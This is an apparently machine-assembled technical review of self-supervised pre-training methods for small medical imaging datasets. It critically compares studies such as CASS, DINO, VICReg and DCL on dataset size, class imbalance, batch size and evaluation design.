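To test the effect of dataset size, Krones pre-trained ViT-S from random weights for 300 epochs on random samples of MIMIC, a large archive of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. He then fine-tuned each encoder for 30 epochs on labelled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and measured the average AUC over 14 findings. GMML is a masked reconstruction method, and SiT combines it with a contrastive loss.

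| Method | 50,000 images | 100,000 images | 250,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.786 |
| GMML | 0.777 | 0.792 | 0.801 |
| SiT | 0.759 | 0.766 | 0.782 |

DINO gained the most from additional images, 0.054 compared with 0.024 for each of the other methods. This matches what El-Nouby and colleagues found on photographs and fits the idea that DINO's many outputs need many examples. The choice of method mattered more than the number of images over much of this range, since GMML on 50,000 X-rays beat DINO on 100,000.

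Krones recommends at least 100,000 images, but his experiment cannot establish a minimum. Every run lasted 300 epochs, so the run on the largest dataset made five times as many updates as the run on the smallest. The extra updates could matter, since pre-training GMML on NIH X-rays for 1,000 epochs instead of 500 raised the AUC from 0.769 to 0.790 in another of his experiments. That gain of 0.021 is larger than the 0.015 GMML gained when the dataset doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 images, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different X-rays. A clinic with 50,000 X-rays should probably train for longer before looking for more images.

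Krones next kept the nominal number of images at 100,000 but changed the type of image. He pre-trained GMML for 1,000 epochs on chest X-rays, on optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans of the retina, or on chest CT slices. He then trained all the encoders to read NIH X-rays and tested them at NIH and at three outside hospitals without further training.

| Starting point for ViT-S | NIH, five findings | Hanoi | San Juan, Spain | Stanford |
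|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.677 | 0.591 | 0.747 | 0.625 |
| ImageNet weights | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.873 | 0.725 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC) | 0.818 | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.741 |
| Retina scans | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.884 | 0.721 |
| Chest CT slices | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.868 | 0.718 |

Only pre-training on chest X-rays clearly beat the ImageNet weights. The gain was small at NIH (0.013) but nearly 0.1 in Hanoi, so a test at the home hospital would have missed most of the benefit. Chest CT did worst of the three, although it shows the same organs as the X-rays. Continuing from the ImageNet weights on CT slices or retina scans also left the encoder slightly worse than the ImageNet weights alone in most of these tests. Krones suggests that the network forgets useful features while it learns from unrelated scans.

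He reports variation across five fine-tuning seeds but not across pre-training runs. Hanoi's scores also varied much more than NIH's, with a standard deviation of 0.034 for the ImageNet weights. This variation is too small to explain the gap of 0.1, but the gaps of about 0.01 elsewhere are less certain.

Another possible reason the CT encoder did worse is that it was trained on images from fewer patients. Krones counted every slice as an image, and the CT collection he sampled covers at most about 6,000 patients, while a sample of 100,000 MIMIC X-rays covers tens of thousands.

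### Why a count of slices misleads

*Less is More* (Wolf, Payer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether removing near-identical slices from CT scans would improve pre-training. It used one collection of 541,439 slices from 900 whole-body scans and another, LIDC, of 244,527 slices from 1,010 lung scans.

Their best filter shrinks each slice to 9 × 8 pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives a 64-bit code. It then removes slices from a scan until no two remaining codes are too similar, with a threshold of six bits. The filter kept about 9% of the slices in each collection, including at least one from every scan.

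They pre-trained a ResNet-50 for 800 epochs with SwAV and then fine-tuned it on three small tasks: detecting COVID-19 (746 slices), identifying organs, and detecting brain haemorrhage (200 slices). They later repeated the LIDC comparison with MoCo and with SparK, a masked reconstruction method for convolutional networks. The table gives the AUCs.

| Pre-training on LIDC | Slices | COVID-19 | Organs | Brain haemorrhage |
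|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.737 | 0.971 | 0.678 |
| SwAV | all | 0.807 | 0.972 | 0.734 |
| SwAV | 9% | 0.823 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| MoCo | all | 0.824 | 0.981 | 0.825 |
| MoCo | 9% | 0.830 | 0.982 | 0.897 |
| SparK | all | 0.828 | 0.981 | 0.919 |
| SparK | 9% | 0.810 | 0.978 | 0.882 |

SwAV and MoCo improved on every task after a filter removed nine-tenths of their pre-training data. Longer training does not explain SwAV's improvement, because its smaller runs lasted the same 800 epochs and so made about a tenth of the updates. Pre-training time on LIDC fell from 280 hours to 27. The filter hurt SparK, which never compares slices and had less to learn from. SparK pre-trained on all the slices was the best of the six options at detecting haemorrhage, so a clinic could switch to SparK instead of filtering its slices.

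The haemorrhage results are the noisiest, because each of the five test folds had only 40 slices. Wolf and colleagues also chose the best stage of pre-training by checking scores on the three tasks every 50 epochs, which may have raised all the scores.

They explain the gain by saying that two neighbouring slices can look more alike than two altered views of one slice, so the encoder cannot tell positive pairs from different images. This explanation fits MoCo, whose queue can hold many neighbours at once. It fits SwAV less well, because in a random batch of 128 from the whole-body collection, only about one slice in 200 has another slice from within ten positions of it. The choice of slices may matter more than the removal of duplicates. On LIDC, keeping every tenth slice barely changed the haemorrhage AUC (0.734 to 0.740), while using the codes to keep the same number raised it to 0.829.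 The codes discard more slices where the anatomy changes slowly, so the remaining set gives more weight to the rest of the body.

Krones and Wolf both studied single slices. For a clinic's scans, the number of patients measures dataset size better than the number of slices, although it doesn't reflect how varied the patients are.

### The dispute over class imbalance

Researchers disagree about how much class imbalance in the unlabelled images harms pre-training. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) argues that methods such as SimCLR, VICReg and SwAV have a built-in bias towards features that divide the data into groups of equal size. This bias helps on ImageNet, where the classes are about equally large, but can hurt on datasets where class sizes differ.

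The preference for equal-sized groups is easiest to see in SwAV, which divides each batch equally among its prototypes. If there are only two prototypes and 10 of 100 patients are sick, dividing the patients into sick and healthy breaks this rule, but dividing them into 50 men and 50 women satisfies it. The encoder would then learn to recognise sex rather than disease. With 3,000 prototypes the conflict is much milder, since the sick patients could occupy 300 of them.

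*Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance* (2021) compares pre-training on balanced and imbalanced sets with the same number of images. Imbalance lowered accuracy less for self-supervised encoders than for supervised ones in every configuration, whether the test images came from the same source as the pre-training images or a different one.

The two findings are compatible. A self-supervised encoder can lose less from class imbalance than a supervised one and still do worse than it would with a preference suited to groups of unequal size. The comparison with supervised pre-training is of limited use to a hospital that lacks the labels for it. The hospital needs to know whether to discard scans of common conditions to even out the classes.

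In *Investigating the Impact of Imbalanced Medical Data*, Laufer, Brokmann and colleagues varied the size of the pre-training set and its ratio of sick to healthy patients, from only healthy to only sick where the data allowed. They used retina photographs and chest CT scans. They pre-trained models to predict where one patch of an image lies relative to the centre patch, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 labelled retina photographs or on a set of 888 lung scans.

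The class ratio had no consistent effect. On retina photographs, doubling the pre-training set from 9,048 to 18,096 raised agreement with the correct grades (quadratic kappa, where 100% is perfect) by about four points on average. Laufer and colleagues conclude that size matters more than balance and advise against discarding data to balance the classes.

The evidence that more unlabelled data helps is weaker than the researchers suggest. The retina test set had only 100 images, and scores for a single setting often varied by three to five points between seeds. On lung scans, more pre-training data helped when the scans came from the target dataset, but the average AUC fell slightly when an outside set grew from 590 scans to 1,200. The researchers also do not report the number of updates, so longer training may explain part of any gain from larger datasets.

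In a control experiment, pre-training on lung scans with random labels, which carry no information about anatomy, gave an AUC of 98.7%. This was as good as the patch task and four points better than no pre-training. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than learned anatomy, perhaps better-scaled starting weights.

The patch task also has no negatives and no clusters, so it does not test the bias toward equal-sized groups that SimCLR and SwAV may have. Keeping the common cases is still sensible advice for a small clinic, because balancing 200 scans, 20 of which show the disease, would mean discarding 160 patients. Wolf and colleagues' filter removes slices but keeps every patient.

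## Comparisons on small medical datasets

Studies of self-supervised pre-training on small medical datasets have reached opposite conclusions. Singh and Cirrone reported that it beat transfer learning on as few as 198 images, even with only 16 images per batch. In a later comparison with many more repeated runs, ordinary supervised training usually did better on datasets of about a thousand images. The two studies used different baselines and starting weights, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Neither study shows that DINO fails with small batches.

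### CASS: a convolutional network and a transformer trained to agree

Singh and Cirrone developed CASS (Cross Architectural Self-Supervision) for 198 muscle-biopsy images from seven patients with dermatomyositis, an autoimmune disease. They argued that existing methods are poorly suited to such data because the usual batch is larger than the whole dataset and training can take days on several graphics cards.

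CASS trains a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B, which has 87 million weights, together. At each step, it alters an image once, feeds the same altered copy to both networks, applies BYOL's loss to their outputs and updates both. A positive pair is therefore the two networks' outputs for the same altered image. The reasoning is that a convolutional network picks up local detail early while a transformer relates distant parts of the image, so each can learn from the other.

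CASS has no negatives, predictor, stop-gradient or teacher, and nothing in its loss stops both networks from collapsing to the same constant output, which would bring the loss to zero. Singh and Cirrone (2023), in *Cross-Architectural Positive Pairs improve the effectiveness of Self-Supervised Learning*, argue that this cannot happen because two different architectures never give exactly the same output. As a safeguard, they add random noise to the outputs whenever the two networks agree exactly. The noise keeps the loss above zero but does not push the outputs for different images apart.

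They saw no collapse in any run. The ImageNet starting weights probably helped, since both networks already produced different outputs for different images, and 900 steps on the biopsies left little time for that to change. Singh, Sizikova and Cirrone (2022), in *CASS*, also tried random starting weights on brain scans and got almost the same scores. That is weak evidence against collapse, because fine-tuning on 5,712 labelled scans can make up for poor pre-training.

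As in BYOL, the batch affects CASS only through batch normalisation, which its ResNet-50 uses, so in theory CASS should not need a large batch.

### How CASS compared with other methods

Singh and Cirrone tested CASS on four datasets. For the transfer-learning baseline, they fine-tuned ImageNet weights directly. They pre-trained every other method for 100 epochs at a batch size of 16, then fine-tuned the whole network for up to 50 epochs on all, 10% or 1% of the training labels. The table gives the scores with all the labels, averaged over five random seeds, as balanced accuracy for ISIC 2019 and F1 for the other datasets.

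| Dataset | Network | Transfer learning | DINO | CASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle biopsies (198 images) | ResNet-50 | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.865 |
| Muscle biopsies | ViT-B | 0.842 | 0.864 | 0.889 |
| Dermofit skin photographs (1,300) | ResNet-50 | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.713 |
| Dermofit | ViT-B | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.667 |
| Brain tumour MRI (7,022) | ResNet-50 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Brain tumour MRI | ViT-B | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.928 |
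| ISIC 2019 skin lesions (25,331) | ResNet-50 | 0.350 | 0.493 | 0.543 |
| ISIC 2019 | ViT-B | 0.420 | 0.541 | 0.582 |

CASS beat DINO in all eight rows. With fewer labels, DINO won three of the twelve comparisons, all with the ResNet-50. On brain MRI, DINO scored 0.634 against CASS's 0.408 with 1% of the labels, and 0.923 against 0.893 with 10%. On the biopsies with 10% of the labels, DINO scored 0.824 against 0.816. Plain transfer learning also beat CASS in these three cases, although Singh and Cirrone state that self-supervised pre-training always beat transfer learning.

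CASS's reported lead over DINO is 3.8%, 5.9% and 10.13% with 1%, 10% and 100% of the labels. With all the labels, the average lead in the table is only 5.1 points, or 2.7 for the ResNet-50 and 7.4 for ViT-B. Adding these two averages gives 10.1, which is probably where the published figure comes from. With 1% of the labels, CASS was 3.7 points worse than DINO on average. The reported 3.8% can be reproduced by counting CASS's 22.6-point loss on brain MRI as zero and again adding the averages for the two networks.

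CASS was faster than DINO, taking 21 minutes rather than 73 on the biopsies and 30 hours rather than 109 on ISIC 2019. This is partly because CASS trains both networks in one run, while DINO needs a separate run for each.

Singh and Cirrone compared BYOL and MAE only on the two smallest datasets. With a ResNet-50, BYOL scored 0.833 on the biopsies, slightly below transfer learning, and 0.664 on Dermofit, slightly above it. With ViT-B, MAE scored 0.837 on the biopsies, also just below transfer learning. On Dermofit, MAE scored 0.562, eight points above DINO's ViT-B score of 0.481. MAE appears worse than DINO in the original comparison because the DINO score used there, 0.678, is from a ResNet-50.

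### DINO at batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32

The case for CASS rests partly on the claim that DINO loses 25% at a batch size of 8, a figure that probably comes from two runs of different lengths. Singh and Cirrone found a much smaller effect in their own sweep, which pre-trained on the biopsies with batches of 8, 16 and 32. The variance of the final F1 score across the three sizes, averaged over the two networks, was 0.000058 for CASS and 0.00015 for DINO. The standard deviations are about 0.8 and 1.2 points, so DINO's F1 scores at its best and worst batch sizes differed by only two or three points.

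Singh and colleagues conclude that CASS is much more robust than DINO, but the variance doesn't show which batch size did best. Most of CASS's variance comes from its ResNet-50, which scored higher in their tests at a batch size of 8 (0.883) than at 16 or 32 (both 0.865).

The results on brain MRI are inconsistent. In the 2022 paper, the score of CASS's transformer fell from 0.932 at a batch size of 8 to 0.918 at 32. In the 2023 version, it rose from 0.920 to 0.932. The scores at 16 and all the standard deviations are identical in the two papers, so one of the tables probably contains an error. The scores also varied between seeds by about as much as they changed with batch size in either paper.

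At a batch size of 16, DINO beat transfer learning in all 20 comparisons across the four datasets and three label fractions. On ISIC 2019 with all the labels, it led by 14 points with the ResNet-50 and 12 with ViT-B. These results are more useful to a clinic than knowing how much DINO loses relative to a batch of 1,024. This sweep cannot measure that loss, because the 138 biopsy training images were too few for a large batch.

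The lead on the biopsies was much smaller, at 0.4 and 2.2 points. One reason may be that 100 epochs take about 111,000 training updates on ISIC 2019 but only 900 on the biopsies. The baseline on ISIC 2019 also looks weak, with a balanced accuracy of only 0.35 despite about 17,700 labelled images. Fine-tuning stopped after five epochs without improvement, which may have been too soon.

### What 40 test images can show

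The biopsy test set has about 40 images, 20% of the 198 in the dataset. For a model that is right on 86% of them, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 40), or 0.055, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. CASS's transformer scored 0.8894 and DINO's scored 0.8639, a gap of 2.6 points, or about one image.

F1 differs from accuracy, and each biopsy image requires five yes-or-no answers, one for each type of cell. If all 200 answers were independent, the margin of error would shrink to about five points, still twice the gap. They are unlikely to be independent, because one badly stained image can cause several wrong answers.

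Both models were also tested on the same 40 images, which makes the comparison between them more precise than two separate scores would suggest. But a gap of one image is still too small to show that CASS is better. Even if the models agreed on the other 39 and only CASS classified the last one correctly, that result could easily have gone the other way. The same caution applies to DINO's lead over transfer learning on this dataset.

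The published scores have very narrow spreads, such as 0.8650 ± 0.0001, which describe repeated training with different random seeds. The test images must have stayed the same, because a new draw of 40 images would have changed the score far more. Singh and Cirrone call the spreads 95% confidence intervals in one place and variances in another, but neither would include the variation from which patients were in the test set.

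They do not mention keeping each patient's images together when they split the data. With an average of 28 images per patient, a random split would almost certainly put images from all seven patients in both the training set and the test set, so the score would measure how well the model reads new images of patients it was trained on. A split by patient would leave one or two new patients for testing.

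Transfer learning with the ResNet-50 scored 0.839 with all 138 labelled biopsies and 0.819 with about 14. On Dermofit, the same tenfold cut in labelled data lowered its score from 0.634 to 0.33. The small drop on the biopsies suggests that they were split at random, which could have put very similar images in the training and test sets, though the biopsy task may simply be easier.

Images from the same patient are also likely to be similar, so 40 images from a few patients carry less information than 40 images from different people. If, for illustration, the correlation between images from the same patient were 0.2, 40 images from seven patients would carry about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the margin of error would be 15 points.

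The other three test sets are larger. Dermofit has about 260 test images, which gives a margin of error of about six points. CASS's 18.6-point lead over DINO with ViT-B is therefore too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but its 3.6-point lead with the ResNet-50 could be. On brain MRI, with 1,310 test images, the 4.4-point lead with the transformer is also larger than the margin of error.

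CASS's larger leads may be due to settings rather than to the idea behind it. Singh and colleagues ran DINO with the settings and image augmentations of its original implementation, which were chosen for photographs. If they also kept DINO's learning-rate rule, DINO's learning rate peaked at 0.00003 with a batch size of 16, compared with 0.001 for CASS.

The choice of image alterations also affects the scores. DINO uses blur and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, and CASS uses neither. When Singh and colleagues added solarisation to CASS on the biopsies, its transformer's score fell from 0.889 to 0.815. Changing only the ResNet-50's optimiser also lowered the transformer's score, to 0.824. On brain MRI, pairing the transformer with the smaller ResNet-18 raised its score from 0.928 to 0.980, a larger gain than CASS's lead over DINO on that dataset. Pairing it with a second transformer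 gave 0.940, which counts against the idea that the transformer mainly needs a convolutional partner.

### Supervised training as the baseline

In 2025, Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, in *Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning*, asked whether self-supervised pre-training beats ordinary training on the labels when both start from random weights and have only the clinic's own dataset. They used four tasks, each with two classes:

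| Task | Images | Average training set |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 or under, or older | Brain MRI | 843 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | Brain MRI | 771 |
| Pneumonia or healthy | Children's chest X-rays | 1,214 |
| Abnormal blood vessels under the retina, or healthy | OCT scans | 33,484 |

The experiment used only the central slice of each brain scan. It tested VICReg with a ResNet-34 on all four tasks and MAE with a small vision transformer on the OCT scans only. Both methods used pre-training batches of 256, about a third of the images in each brain dataset, so the experiment tested small datasets rather than small batches.

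VICReg's dependence on the batch is also unlikely to explain its results. Espis and colleagues gave it 512 outputs instead of the usual 8,192. With a batch size of 256, its covariance term can fall to about 1, compared with 3 at VICReg's standard settings, so chance correlations should have interfered less than usual. Having fewer outputs may itself have hurt performance, since VICReg did much better on ImageNet with 8,192 outputs than with 256.

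The supervised network trained on the labels with the same image alterations as VICReg. Espis and colleagues then froze every encoder and trained a new linear layer on top of each. They tried 100%, 10% and 5% of the labels, plus 1% for the OCT scans, and five class mixtures ranging from 10% to 90% healthy. VICReg could always pre-train on all the images, while the supervised network could train only on the labelled ones.

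The study kept each patient's images in either the training set or the test set, never both. It repeated each experiment 30 times on the smaller datasets and five times on the OCT scans, with a new draw of training and test images each time. Its measure of uncertainty therefore includes variation from the choice of test images, which the spreads for CASS do not.

Supervised training outperformed self-supervised pre-training in most settings on all four datasets, even with 5% of the labels (about 40 images in the brain tasks). The exception was the retinal OCT task with 1% of the labels (about 335 images), where both self-supervised methods did much better, and MAE was especially strong when the classes were balanced. A shortage of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because supervised training outperformed the self-supervised methods on the brain tasks with even fewer labels. The number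 of unlabelled images probably mattered more, at about 800 for the brain tasks and over 33,000 for the retinal task.

Self-supervised methods had no advantage under class imbalance either. Every method did worst when only 10% of the training images came from the healthy group (or, in the age task, the younger group), and self-supervised methods generally lost more performance. VICReg's results also varied a lot between repeats, which is a problem for a clinic that can train only once.

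The design put self-supervision at a disadvantage. Only the supervised encoder was trained on the labels before being frozen. On ImageNet, full fine-tuning closed a ten-point gap between MAE and DINO, so it might have narrowed the gap here too. Espis and colleagues took their settings from earlier papers without tuning them, and trained VICReg for at most about 4,000 updates on each brain dataset. They also kept the version of each encoder with the lowest training loss, which may not be the best one for new patients. They call their results a conservative estimate of what self-supervision can do.

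Another way to let the encoder learn from the labels is to train on them and the self-supervised task at the same time. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Munia, Nayla and colleagues, 2026) compared this joint training with the usual two stages for eight methods, and neither approach was consistently better. The comparison used the Dice score for segmentation, which measures the overlap between predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1. On chest X-rays with 10% of the labels, joint training raised the score of a method that learns to colour images from 0.726 to 0.886. With all the labels, it lowered the score of a method that learns to recognise rotations from 0.920 to 0.594.

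### Frozen ImageNet features as the baseline

Chattopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Low-Resource Medical Image Analysis*, also started from random weights but were more optimistic. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 for 250 epochs on three small datasets with SimCLR, SimSiam, VICReg and DCL, the version of SimCLR that removes the factor q from the gradient. They used batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64 because a batch of 128 did not fit on their 16 GB GPU. The table compares the accuracy of a small classifier trained on each frozen encoder with that of a classifier trained on frozen features from supervised ImageNet training.

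| Encoder | Breast biopsies (1,820 images) | Colorectal tissue (5,000) | Chest X-rays (5,856) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet features | 91.6% | 91.1% | 79.8% |
| SimCLR | 92.5% | 87.4% | 76.1% |
| DCL | 93.9% | 92.1% | 79.0% |
| SimSiam | 90.8% | 89.8% | 77.6% |
| VICReg | 93.9% | 91.5% | 81.7% |

The best self-supervised method beat the ImageNet features on each dataset, by 2.3, 1.0 and 1.9 points. But only six of the twelve self-supervised scores were higher than the ImageNet scores, and picking the best of four methods after seeing the results favours self-supervision. All three leads are also within the margins of error, which are roughly 2.6, 1.7 and 2.3 points for test sets of about 364, 1,000 and 1,171 images. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split the images at random, which may have put the same patient in both the training and test sets. That would help an encoder pre-trained on those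 patients' images more than one pre-trained only on photographs.

Always answering "pneumonia" would score 73% on the chest X-rays, so the models' scores are less impressive than they look. SimCLR scored only three points higher, and SimSiam's k-NN accuracy was lower, at 71.5%.

Changing the batch size between 16 and 64 had no consistent effect on SimCLR or DCL, although in theory SimCLR should improve with larger batches. This may be because similar-looking medical images provide hard negatives even in a small batch. VICReg improved with larger batches, while SimSiam usually performed best at an intermediate size. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that methods without negatives suit small medical datasets better, but the table doesn't support this well. DCL, a contrastive method, outperformed SimSiam on all three datasets and did worse than VICReg on only one.

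### Few labels, many unlabelled scans

A hospital may have a large archive but few labels. Wolf, Payer and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *Dealing with Small Annotated Datasets for Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*. They pre-trained a ResNet-50 on all the LIDC lung slices, comparing SwAV, MoCo, SparK and BYOL. Each pre-training run took about 30 days on one graphics card. They then shrank the labelled sets for three tasks and fine-tuned the whole network each time. They later used the same tasks to test the removal of near-identical slices.

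With all the labels, BYOL, SparK, MoCo and SwAV each had a higher AUC than training from scratch on every task. BYOL was the best at detecting COVID-19 with all 425 training images, with an AUC of 0.854 against 0.828 for SparK. When Wolf and colleagues halved that training set, SparK's AUC stayed constant and became the highest of the four. On the organ task, cutting the training set from 13,952 images to 1,395 lowered SparK's AUC by 0.015, while MoCo's fell by 3.6%, SwAV's by 4.5% and BYOL's by 9%.

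Wolf and colleagues recommend SparK when there are fewer than about 150 labelled images per class, but suggest having at least 60, because every method's F1 fell below 0.7 at around 50 to 70 images per class. They warn that both thresholds depend on the task. Singh and Cirrone's F1 of about 0.82 with 14 labelled biopsies is surprisingly high by comparison, which is another reason to suspect that their test images resembled the training images.

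Masked reconstruction is not the best method for all medical images, despite SparK's success. *Pretext Matters* (Ivezić, Pleasure and colleagues, 2026) pre-trained ViT-S on either 4.7 million ultrasound frames or 5 million patches of pathology slides. It compared MAE with DINOv3, a successor to DINO that also predicts hidden patches, and I-JEPA, which predicts a teacher's representation of hidden regions instead of their pixels. MAE had the lowest AUC on all eight ultrasound tasks. For detecting fatty liver, I-JEPA's AUC was 0.987, against 0.867 for DINOv3 and 0.659 for MAE. DINOv3 did best on all five pathology tasks.

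Ivezić and colleagues explain this by where the diagnostic signs are. Fatty liver changes the texture of the whole organ, while a pathologist looks for small details in individual cells. This is plausible, but I-JEPA's AUC was below 0.58 on four of the pathology tasks, which is close to chance, so unsuitable default settings may be part of the cause. The encoders also stayed frozen, which tends to put MAE at a disadvantage, whereas Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned SparK. None of this tests small pre-training sets, but it suggests that a ranking of methods on biopsies may not hold for ultrasound.

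### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Pre-training images | Baseline | Encoder in the final test | Self-supervised result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Cirrone | 138 to about 17,700 | ImageNet weights, fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | DINO better in 20 of 20 comparisons, CASS in 17 of 20 |
| Espis and colleagues | 771 to 33,484 | Labels only, from random weights | Frozen | Worse in most settings; better on OCT with 1% of labels |
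| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | About 1,300 to 4,100 | ImageNet features, frozen | Frozen | Better in 6 of 12 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 244,527 | Labels only, from random weights | Fine-tuned | Better in 12 of 12 by AUC |

The choice of baseline can make two compatible results look contradictory. Espis and colleagues and Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same collection of children's chest X-rays and pre-trained VICReg from random weights. VICReg performed worse than supervised training in the first study and better than frozen ImageNet features in the second. Both results can be true because frozen ImageNet features are not adapted to X-rays, while a supervised network learns from every labelled X-ray. Neither group tested the baseline a clinic would be most likely to use, ImageNet weights fine-tuned on the clinic's own labels.

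Singh and Cirrone did use that baseline, but they also started their self-supervised runs from ImageNet weights. Their networks already had useful features, so 900 steps of pre-training at a small batch size only had to adjust them. Espis and colleagues trained their networks from scratch on about 800 images. DINO's success at a batch size of 16 therefore doesn't show that it could learn from 138 images alone. Further pre-training from ImageNet weights may still be useful, despite VICReg's failure.

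Dataset size is the most likely reason why Wolf and colleagues disagree with Espis and colleagues, since both compared pre-training with supervised training from random weights. Wolf and colleagues had about 300 times as many unlabelled images as the brain tasks, though their slices came from only 1,010 patients. Full fine-tuning would also have helped their self-supervised encoders, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The reversal within the OCT task is better evidence, because the network and the test stayed the same as the labels shrank. It shows that a large unlabelled collection can make up for scarce labels, but not how large that collection must be.

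The groups also differed in how much they tuned each method. Singh and Cirrone chose their own settings for CASS and left DINO with settings meant for photographs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tuned the classifier for each self-supervised method and dataset. Espis and colleagues did no tuning, but they gave their supervised baseline strong image alterations and a loss that corrects for class imbalance. Tuning on datasets this small can easily lead to the wrong setting, because the validation set may have very few images, such as the 20 used for the biopsies.

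A fairer experiment would use one dataset of about 800 images and compare training on labels alone with self-supervised pre-training followed by full fine-tuning, starting each from random weights and from ImageNet weights. All four versions would need the same tuning budget and repeated splits by patient. This design would separate the effect of the starting weights from the effect of the pre-training, which none of these four studies does.

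## Methods built for small batches, and what they show about the cause

Several methods built for small batches remove one suspected cause of the accuracy loss and leave most of the training unchanged, which makes it possible to test that cause. For example, if a small batch hurts SimCLR because it supplies too few negatives, then supplying more negatives without enlarging the batch should restore the accuracy. The results support two explanations from theory, a stalled gradient in contrastive methods and statistics computed from too few images in methods such as VICReg. They are less informative about BYOL and DINO. Nearly all the evidence comes from the designers of the new methods, who usually ran the older methods at default settings.

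### Removing the stall from SimCLR

SimCLR's gradient contains the factor q, which shrinks towards zero in a small batch once the positive pair is easy to match. Decoupled Contrastive Learning (DCL) removes q by leaving the positive out of the denominator:

loss = −s₊/τ + log Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ).

The pull towards the positive then has the same strength at every batch size. Yeh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with each loss, for 200 epochs at a temperature of 0.1, and evaluated it with a linear probe.

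| Batch size | SimCLR | SimCLR with DCL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 66.1% |
| 512 | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| 256 | 61.8% | 65.9% |
| 128 | 60.6% | 64.3% |
| 64 | 58.9% | 63.4% |
| 32 | 56.8% | 61.5% |

On ImageNet, SimCLR dropped 8.3 points between the largest and smallest batch with its own loss function, and 4.6 points with DCL. The stall therefore accounts for a little under half of the drop.

The rest may come from the bias in the gradient. DCL does not correct this bias, because its loss still takes the logarithm of a sum over the batch. The bias should matter most when a batch rarely contains an image that resembles the anchor. In a batch of 32, the chance that at least one other image shares the anchor's class is 96% with ten equal classes and 3% with a thousand. The results fit this pattern: when the batch shrank from 512 to 32, DCL lost nothing on CIFAR-10 (ten classes), 2.0 points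 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 3.0 on CIFAR-100 and 4.3 on all of ImageNet. The datasets also differ in size and difficulty, so the pattern is only suggestive.

MoCo allows a cleaner test of the stall because researchers can change the number of negatives without changing the batch. At each step, the newest representations enter a queue of negatives and the oldest leave. A slowly updated copy of the encoder produces these representations, so old and new entries stay comparable. Yeh and colleagues found that shortening the queue from 65,536 entries lowered scores by up to 5.9 points with the ordinary loss but only 0.4 with DCL. With a queue of 256, the ordinary loss scored 54.7% and DCL scored 60.8%.

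A queue of 256 holds about as many negatives as SimCLR gets from a batch of 128. At that batch size, SimCLR with DCL still scored 1.8 points lower than at 1,024. Some of this remaining drop is therefore probably unrelated to the number of negatives. Noisier gradients and a poorly matched learning rate are the obvious possible causes.

SogCLR, which Yuan and colleagues proposed alongside their error bound, is designed to reduce the bias. For each training image, it keeps a running average of the sum over that image's negatives, and divides by this average instead of the current batch's sum. Over many steps, the average includes many different negatives. After 800 epochs on ImageNet, SogCLR reached 69.4% at a batch size of 256, compared with 69.3% for SimCLR at 8,192.

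This result can't separate the effect of the bias from that of the stall, because the loss in SogCLR also leaves the positive out of the denominator. Stored negatives did at least as well in the comparison that Yuan and colleagues cite, where an improved MoCo reached 71.1% at a batch size of 256. A batch of 256 is already large for a clinic that works with three-dimensional scans.

### Accumulating gradients and caching them

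Plain gradient accumulation does not help SimCLR, because each anchor is still compared only with the negatives in its own small batch. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021), which trained contrastive models on image-text pairs, also warns against using plain accumulation with a contrastive loss.

Gradient caching does add negatives. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, introduced it for text models. Applied to SimCLR with a batch of 4,096, on a graphics card that holds only 8 images, it would work like this:

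1. Pass all 4,096 images through the network, 8 at a time, and keep only the final outputs of 128 numbers per view.
2. Compute the loss from all the outputs together, so that each anchor has 8,190 negatives, and store the gradient of the loss with respect to each output.
3. Pass the same views through the network again, 8 images at a time, and use the stored gradients to work out the change in each weight. Add up these changes and update the weights once.

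The loss depends on the network only through its outputs, so the gradients summed over the small batches equal the exact gradient for the large batch. The outputs for 8,192 views take up about 4 megabytes. Caching requires an extra pass through the network for every image. It should also work for VICReg and Barlow Twins, whose losses need only the outputs. Caching doesn't fix batch normalisation, which would still compute its means from 8 images at a time.

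Caching also doesn't add images to the dataset. With 138 biopsies, the largest possible batch is the whole training set, and 100 epochs at that batch size would give only 100 updates. Caching suits a hospital that has a large archive but a graphics card with little memory.

### A third view for BYOL

BYOL doesn't use negatives, so Li, Togo and colleagues (2022) added views instead in *TRIBYOL*. Their method takes three views of each image, adds a second teacher network and trains the online network to match both teachers' outputs. They trained a ResNet-50 for 80 epochs on small photographs and evaluated it with a linear probe.

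| Method | STL-10, B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 | CIFAR-10, B = 32 | B = 64 | B = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 10.0% | 65.2% | 71.8% | 58.4% | 71.3% | 75.6% |
| BYOL | 49.6% | 80.1% | 84.9% | 68.7% | 81.5% | 83.8% |
| TriBYOL | 75.4% | 83.2% | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 87.3% |

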